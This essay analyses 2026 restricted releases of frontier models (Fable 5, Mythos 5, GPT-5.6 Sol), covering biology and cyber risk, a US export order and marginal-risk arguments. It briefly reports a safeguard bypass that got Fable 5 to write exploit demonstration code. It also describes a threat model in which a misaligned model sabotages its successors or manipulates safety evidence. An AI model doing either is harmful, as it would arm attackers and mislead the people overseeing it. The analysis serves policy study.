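Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions in Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly by letting through more everyday health and educational questions. Professional biology remained blocked. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, published later that month, biologists and chemists could use Anthropic's Opus models, and the company had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme developed with the US government. *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply for access to the newest Mythos model.

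#### Telling defenders from attackers

A company that asks to test its own software can show that it owns the code, and an AI developer can forbid the company to attack anyone else's. Biology has no equivalent limit, because knowledge about a disease applies to everyone who could catch it. Biologists may also need dangerous material for legitimate work. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against.

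Scientific credentials are weak evidence of a defensive purpose. In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The company said it had blocked the scientists (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that covert accounts had connected through the United States to get around regional blocks. Such research does not prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, but a state weapons programme could supply its scientists with real laboratories and impressive references. Vetting therefore works better against lone amateurs than against the most capable attackers.

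### Is the biological ability dangerous yet?

The largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices modest help at most. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

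The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, and nobody received instructions on how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without it, although chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.059). The AI group also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6).

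A lack of hands-on skill seems to have been one obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows laboratory technique better than text. The models also often made mistakes when participants asked which DNA pieces and chemicals to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

The lack of a significant difference is only limited evidence of safety. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect.

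The trial differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would be serious obstacles for an attacker, but they had only eight weeks and could work only during the sessions. The models lacked the screening programs that protect public versions, so the trial was a better measure of how much the models could help than of how much help a member of the public could get from them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers of the tested models, helped fund the trial, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over its design.

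The models' age matters more. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Most participants were undergraduates, so the trial is relevant to the lower thresholds, which concern people with basic training. It did not test whether a model can help experts develop something new.

#### Anthropic's judgements of newer models

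Anthropic considers its 2026 models more dangerous. In August, it wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also wrote that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities that person could not find elsewhere. The company treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 in its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

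Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to judge whether its models reach the upper threshold, CB-2. It placed Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, again acknowledging some uncertainty.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, criticises Anthropic's reliance on labour-intensive human evaluations. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May. Human evaluations may capture skills that automated tests miss, but they are harder for outsiders to repeat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubted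 that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Anthropic's judgements and the trial's results can both be right, because they cover models about a year apart and a model can help experts plan research without giving novices the practical skill to carry it out. The evidence is strong enough to justify blocking the most dangerous help, since a mistaken block does far less harm than a successful attack. It is weaker support for giving a wide group of defenders that help.

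### Automated AI research

AI research has different thresholds because, if models can do most of the work of improving AI, new dangers may appear faster than people can find and control them.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The framework then requires High-standard security. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. Reaching Critical triggers the same halt as in biology.

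Anthropic can also meet its threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, study its models' alignment, and publish the main findings for outside review. Its November securities filing showed that it can meet this threshold without having to stop.

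#### Who would the defenders be?

The closest equivalent to software maintainers would be safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems under human control. There is a good argument for letting them use a new model first, because if AI speeds up research, the people who get it first can do more, and safety work needs to stay ahead of the systems it is meant to control. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it moved safety research to its more secure systems before other work on Astra.

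But safety researchers cannot produce anything as definite as a patch. A maintainer can check that an attack no longer works, but a model that behaves well in a safety test may behave differently elsewhere. A good safety technique also protects people only if developers adopt it, and it may speed up the race, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful for research.

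A more basic problem is that the researchers would depend on the system they are trying to make safe. Anthropic warns that AI systems may do much of the research behind future risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. If safety researchers rely on a misaligned model, their head start may leave them falsely reassured. A maintainer fixing an ordinary software bug doesn't have this worry.

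#### Internal use is the risky deployment

Keeping a model inside the company protects against most people who might use it to attack computers or make weapons, but it does little about automated research, because the model can do that research on the largest scale inside the company.

Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems reflects this. Anthropic expects the danger to be greatest, for now, in systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, since those systems could influence how their successors are trained and tested. It also recommends that AI companies guard against misuse by their own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO".

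Restrictions on outside users do not address these dangers. Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits on its help with building other frontier models. The *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explained that the company did not want to speed up the developers most willing to break its terms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on that document, considers this motive legitimate but possibly partly competitive. But Anthropic's own researchers could still use its models to build the next ones.

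Giving safety researchers first use is therefore closer to testing a model before wider internal deployment than to giving defenders early access. It can be valuable if they study the model under tight containment and other teams wait for the results. If the rest of the company starts using the model for research at the same time, safety researchers have no head start.

### What makes a domain suitable for defenders first

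Four properties largely determine whether early access for defenders is a good idea:

| Property | Cybersecurity | Biology | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of defence | Days to months for most software | Months to years | Unknown, because nobody can reliably test whether the problem is solved |
| Reversibility | Often possible, at a cost | Often impossible once a disease spreads | Possibly none if people lose control |
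| Identifying defenders | Fairly easy when they own the systems they test | Harder, because similar research can serve either purpose | Hard, because safety work can also make models more capable |
| Need for the dangerous ability | Often high, to find flaws and prove they matter | High for some vaccines and treatments, low for much detection and planning | Researchers must study the model, but need not let it run their research |

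A developer should first ask whether defenders need the dangerous ability. If they can do their work without it, the developer can help them and keep the ability blocked for everyone. This is probably true of much of the work that OpenAI supports through Rosalind Biodefense, such as modelling epidemics or planning public-health measures. A vaccine team that has to work with a dangerous pathogen may need the ability, and in that case the developer should also consider the other properties.

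The more reversible the harm, the more error a developer can tolerate. The developer can make up for slow defence by restricting the model for longer, as long as the safeguards hold and attackers cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere. It can make up for imperfect vetting by monitoring use, if early misuse does limited damage. Neither remedy is enough when the first failure could be catastrophic.

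These properties also vary within a domain. A factory controller that nobody can update has more in common with biology than a web browser does. Software that screens DNA orders can be updated in days, even though it protects against a biological threat. Developers should therefore judge each defensive project separately, instead of applying one rule to all of cybersecurity and another to all of biology.

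## When is no special restriction justified, and who decides?

A developer can justify releasing a model without special restrictions if attackers can already get the same ability elsewhere, if the evidence of danger is weak, or if a restriction would hurt defenders more than attackers. All three arguments depend on disputed facts, so it matters who judges them. In June 2026 the US government overrode a developer's judgement for the first time, forcing Anthropic to take two models offline after learning of a way to bypass one model's safeguards, although Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models.

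### When the ability is already available

Withholding a model whose marginal risk is small denies it to the public and to defenders but does little to hinder attackers. The case against withholding it is strongest when attackers already have an equally useful model with published weights, because that model's developer can't withdraw it.

The comparison has to cover each ability separately, because a model that is no better than its rivals at finding flaws may still be much better at exploiting them. Attempts to reproduce Mythos Preview's discoveries show why this distinction matters.

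#### Could other models find what Mythos Preview found?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described several of the model's discoveries in detail, and security companies tried to repeat them with publicly available models. The best-known attempt was by AISLE, a startup that builds AI security tools, whose founder describes it in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort). AISLE gave each model only the function that contained the flaw, rather than a whole program to search, along with some explanation of the surrounding system and sometimes a hint about the kind of error. All eight models found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a small open model that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open model worked out the full chain of errors, but another classified the code as secure.

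AISLE's test mostly measures recognition, because its models judged code that somebody already knew was faulty. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had to pick out suspicious code from a large program.

A model that is good at recognition can still be useless for discovery if it raises too many false alarms. Fort later gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce about 6,670 reports, of which ten would be right. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since a repaired function looks much like the broken one. But even a 5% rate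 would produce about 500 false reports along with the ten correct ones.

Fort acknowledges these limits and argues that good software around the model can select the code to examine and discard the false alarms. In the comments on *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort also points out that AISLE's full system has found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in real software. This is good evidence that people could discover serious flaws without Mythos Preview, but it does not show that small models were enough, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and a great deal of human expertise.

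Vidoc Security, another security company, ran a test that came closer to discovery. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and told them which file to examine, but not which part of it. The model divided the file into sections, and a separate agent checked each one and could consult the rest of the program. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, an encryption library, in all three attempts. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither fully identified the flaws in the video software FFmpeg or the encryption library wolfSSL. Knowing the right file in advance was a large advantage, because each file cost up to $30 to scan and a program with 10,000 files could cost as much as $300,000.

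Neither company tried to build a complete working attack, the task at which Mythos Preview stood out. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

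In April, then, Anthropic could have made a fair marginal-risk argument for releasing a model that only found flaws, but the argument would have been weak for a model that also built exploits as well as Mythos Preview did.

#### Why every developer can point to another

Suppose two companies each have a model that would let attackers carry out 100 break-ins, and attackers need only one of the models. If the first company expects the second to release its model, it can truthfully argue that its own release would not enable any more break-ins. The second can argue the same about the first. Both release, and attackers carry out the 100 break-ins, even though each company's argument was valid.

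To avoid this, a company should count only models that attackers can use now, and should account for their safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) reported that the new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while generating about a third as much text. Because only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview, it would still have been a poor justification for releasing an equally capable model without safeguards.

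A fair comparison would also give both models the same task, budget and information. These rules stop companies from excusing one another in a circle, but a company that carelessly releases a dangerous model still lowers the baseline for everyone else.

### When the finding is weak

No developer can prove that a capable model is safe, so a rule that restricted every model suspected of being dangerous could restrict every capable model. Mistaken restrictions do harm, and they can last a long time if the developer has to prove that the model isn't dangerous before lifting them.

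The usual example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version and held back the full one. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers had already published a replica in August. Many people in the field came to regard the restriction as unnecessary, and some had dismissed it as publicity from the start.

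Defenders of the decision reply that OpenAI had to make it without hindsight. The staged release took nine months, gave outside researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how to detect it, and let OpenAI stop if misuse appeared. A precaution is not a mistake just because the harm never happens. A better criticism is that OpenAI had little evidence of danger, only fluent text and a theory about how people might abuse it, whereas developers in 2026 had models that built working exploits.

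Weak evidence can still justify a short restriction while somebody gathers better evidence. It is a poor reason for an indefinite one.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders on 9 June 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

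#### The government's grounds

The letter's stated reason was espionage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to the Reuters report in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also told Anthropic that they knew a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this concern to researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

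The government had a reasonable case for acting on this. Apart from its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Within three days of Fable 5's release, the government knew that someone had bypassed part of those safeguards. It could not yet know whether the same method would unlock much more, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that would. A brief suspension would give officials time to check.

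#### Stamos's objection

*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic's tests supported this finding, as several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

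Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only its "safety margin". The company blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. A trick that gets some of the harmless requests through is a fault in the safeguards, but it gives an attacker very little. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, though Stamos's review supports it.

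These comparisons are a strong answer to the Amazon report, but they do not address the concern about Mythos 5, which was more capable than the public models. The government did not argue that concern in any detail. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from specific countries, yet excluded all foreign nationals, and did not explain which military uses the models enabled.

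The essay also questions whether answering a prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

#### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. His letter covered "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also committed to working with the government on standards and releases for the two models. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned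 to the public on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the 18 days offline added little safety.

### Did the order hurt defenders more than attackers?

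Restrictions can favour attackers because defenders obey them while criminals use whatever they can get. More than 80 security executives and experts argued in an open letter against the June order that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports many of the letter's arguments. Stamos added that the demonstrations that seemed to alarm the White House also help security teams understand how to protect their systems.

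Two of the letter's claims are hard to reconcile. If other public models could do everything for an attacker that Fable 5 could, they could do the same for a defender, so defenders would have lost little security help when Fable 5 disappeared. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious because, according to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, which defenders can use to test their own systems. That loss may still have been modest for organisations that kept Mythos Preview, since Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only slightly better.

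The order was still poorly targeted. The known weakness was in the public model, but the vetted defenders lost the ability that was hardest to replace. Some of them regained access to Mythos 5 first, which partly corrected this. Others waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners.

The argument that a restriction harms defenders is weaker when attackers have no equivalent tool, because the restriction then stops attackers too. Giving trusted defenders access can also reduce the harm. The argument is therefore usually a better reason for making exceptions to a restriction than for having no restriction.

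### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's list

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers. It had planned a general launch, but the administration asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical in cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI's framework did not require it to limit such a model to selected customers.

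OpenAI had some reasons of its own for a phased release, and acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But it objected to making this kind of government process the default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders", among others. Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the participants' names with the government, while O'Brien reports that the administration had to approve them.

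| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's plan** | Public release with cyber work blocked | Vetted defenders only | Public release with safeguards |
| **Government action** | Export licence requirement | Export licence requirement | Request to the company |
| **Access during the restriction** | Nobody | Nobody until 26 June, then listed organisations | About 20 customers |
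| **End of the restriction** | Controls lifted 30 June, access restored 1 July | Controls lifted 30 June, with wider access to follow | Go-ahead reported 8 July |

The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so the June order to the company could have been a reprisal. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the limits on Sol as showing that the policy did not apply only to Anthropic. The limits do suggest this, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

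### A voluntary system that works like licensing

President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order calls for a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to those models and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get them early.

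Government access lasts up to 30 days and comes before release to other trusted partners, so a developer that allowed the full period could delay outside defenders' access to the model by a month. The order otherwise favours defence. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches, and asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools.

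The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that it works as licensing anyway, because the administration now decides what standards apply to a model, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company may refuse a request, but it knows what happened to Anthropic. Elsewhere on the political spectrum, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

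A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to a CNBC story carried by ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable to the order, arguing that any workable review system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

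The critics have the better argument about how the system works in practice. Companies will find it hard to refuse a request from a government that has just taken a competitor's product offline in one evening. Yet the system lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a good licensing law would provide. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration completed the framework in early August but still had not published it on 13 October.

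*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts those with published weights. The exemption is hard to justify by risk, since releasing a model's weights is harder to undo than releasing a closed model. It may matter little while open American models are less capable than closed ones, but it would matter a great deal if they caught up.

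### Company or government?

A company knows far more about its own model than officials do. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government then approved the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that officials changed their position based on verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

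Governments also have other relevant information, such as intelligence about foreign attackers. The NSA's benchmark could let them compare unreleased models from companies that keep their results secret from one another. Judging marginal risk well requires that comparison, but there is little sign that the government made it in June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

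Companies and officials also have incentives that can bias their judgment. A company earns little from a model it withholds, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were exploring stock-market listings in June. Officials have a reason to restrict too much, because the public will blame them for an attack they could have prevented but rarely notices the benefits of a model they allowed. Politics can bias officials further. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the earlier dispute was the reason. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use secret control over access to help a political party or a favoured company.

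In principle, a government is easier to hold to account than a company. Outsiders have no right of appeal when a company decides to release or withhold a model, but they can challenge officials in court, question them in Congress and vote against the politicians who appointed them. Secrecy weakened those checks in June. The public saw Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later, and *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) shows that members of Congress had to ask for the factual basis of Lutnick's letter.

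The order's critics accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

Companies that host their own models can act as quickly as governments and with more precision. In August, OpenAI paused the insecure part of its work on Astra within a day of its first warning and let safer work continue. The June order was imposed in one evening but took 18 days to undo. It was aimed at foreign users but cut off everyone, because Anthropic had no time to build a way to identify them.

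The government's power is therefore most useful in an emergency, when a company refuses to act or does not know what officials know. Speed then matters more than precision, so a short restriction based on weak evidence can be reasonable. After the first few days, officials should have to show that the model gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. In June, the clearest published evidence on that question came from Anthropic, and it suggested that attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

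## What evidence separates risk reduction from commercial framing?

The best evidence of risk reduction is a decision that a company probably wouldn't have made for profit alone, such as turning away paying customers it had the capacity to serve. Companies have published little evidence of that kind. Independent tests show that the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, the best-known restricted release of 2026, are real, but not why Anthropic restricted it. The public record moderately supports the view that dangerous-capability findings changed how Anthropic released its Mythos models and how OpenAI released Astra. For Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon, the record gives little support to either risk reduction or commercial framing as the explanation.

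### Three questions that are easy to merge

Arguments about restricted releases often merge three questions:

- Does the model have the dangerous ability?
- Did the release plan lower the risk?
- Would the company have chosen the same plan for profit?

A company's profit motive does not show that it has exaggerated a danger, and the danger does not show that the company's plan is protective. Critics tend to make the first inference and companies the second. If a dangerous model goes to defenders who lack the staff to fix what it finds, the plan achieves little, however sincere the company is. A company that cares only about money can still choose a plan that prevents attacks.

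Suppose a company would earn $100 million in a quarter by selling a model to everyone and $120 million by restricting it, because the restriction attracts large security customers and avoids lawsuits. If the restriction also prevents 30 break-ins, the organisations that would have been broken into are equally safe whether the company acted for profit or to protect them.

Motive matters mainly because it helps predict what the company will do next. If a rival's launch cut the earnings from the restricted plan to $80 million, a company that had restricted the model for profit would now sell it to everyone, while one that had acted on the finding would keep the restriction for as long as it still prevented attacks. Companies judge their own safeguards under the frameworks, so outsiders have good reason to ask what drives that judgement.

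### Independent tests of Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI's task was to find out whether the model was a real step forward, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI has run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems.

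AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

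The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack and none of the defensive software that companies often use, and the test did not penalize Mythos Preview for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial site.

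A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The difference between versions explains some of the early scepticism. People had pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling, did about as well as Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Other comparisons used tests on which both models were close to the maximum score.

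A well-known sceptical argument also relies on a test that models have nearly mastered, which can't register a large improvement. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, notes that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and calls this "solid incremental progress". That was a fair reading of the scores, but on harder tests of building exploits, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. Newport's argument holds up better for finding flaws, where Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models is less clear.

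Mythos Preview was also part of a wider acceleration. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Because a rival's model also beat the trend on a government's tests, it is less likely that Anthropic invented the danger. The same result means that Anthropic's model was less exceptional than its publicity might suggest.

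AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does not appear to have published an assessment of Mythos Preview. It does publish some similar tests, such as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights. Other evidence from the US government is more limited. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited the flaws the model found immediately.

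### The critics and the replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summarises Anthropic's conduct as "Scare, hype, release." Anthropic warned that its model was too dangerous to release, the company's valuation rose, and two months later it put a version of the model on sale. Marcus points out that several people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement about GPT-2, including Dario Amodei, later moved to Anthropic, and argues that they have used the same method for seven years.

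Others suspect that the warnings are meant to influence regulators or investors. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram quotes the investor David Sacks accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting rules that suit the company and burden its competitors. Ingram also cites the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who calls this kind of talk "business negging", in which a company insults its own product in a way that makes it sound more powerful.

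Anthropic replies that its safeguards had improved. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, attributed the June release to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place", according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the business newsletter Stratechery finds it credible that the Mythos models are better at exploiting security flaws and that a cautious release was justified, though it warns that people can get around guardrails. O'Brien reports that even Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, later conceded "some truth" in the warnings.

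Marcus's sequence of events is accurate, but a sincere company that found a dangerous ability, warned people and built safeguards would also attract attention and then release the model. Changes made between the warning and the release can help distinguish risk reduction from commercial framing. OpenAI eventually published the full GPT-2, whereas Anthropic blocked the most dangerous cyber work in its public model and kept it blocked.

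Government attention led to an order that took Anthropic's two best models offline. This is only weak evidence against the regulatory theory, that Anthropic hoped to profit from such attention, because the company may not have foreseen the order when it issued its warnings in April.

### Two rival explanations

The dispute about motive is easier to test by asking whether the finding changed the release or the company would have released the model in the same way without it. Even if the finding changed nothing, the company need not have lied, since it might honestly believe that its model is dangerous and also lack the computing power to sell it widely.

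| Evidence | If the finding changed the release | If the same release would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Plans change soon after the test, and wider release follows progress on safeguards | Release follows a sales calendar, a share offering or a rival's launch |
| Prices | Subsidies go mainly to defenders who could not otherwise pay | Discounts go mainly to likely future customers |
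| Choice of partners | The company picks those whose software most people depend on | The company picks those who spend or invest the most |
| Forgone revenue | The company turns away customers it could have served | The company loses little, because it had no finished product or spare capacity |
| Computing shortages | The restriction continues after new capacity arrives | The restriction ends when new capacity arrives |
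| Publicity | Warnings include details that defenders can check and use | Warnings dwell on the model's power and offer little detail |
| Exit conditions | The company writes measurable conditions in advance | Conditions are vague, or appear shortly before the launch |
| A rival's release | The company reassesses what attackers can now do | The company quickly matches the rival's terms |

Most real evidence fits both columns to some degree. What matters is how much better it fits one than the other.

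#### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Multiplying the odds of the first hypothesis against the second before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

In an invented example, 80% of companies that changed a release because of a finding would publish a dramatic warning, but so would 60% of companies that had planned the same release anyway. A warning is therefore about 1.3 times as likely (80 ÷ 60) when the finding changed the release. Someone who started with even odds that it did should raise the probability only from 50% to 57% after seeing a warning.

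Now suppose the company refuses a large order from a customer who would do no defensive work, even though it has the computing power to fill the order. Perhaps 50% of companies acting on a finding would do this, and 10% of the others. That ratio of 5 raises the probability that the company is acting on a finding from 50% to 83%. A refusal is less common than a warning under either hypothesis, but it is much stronger evidence because companies without a safety reason would rarely refuse.

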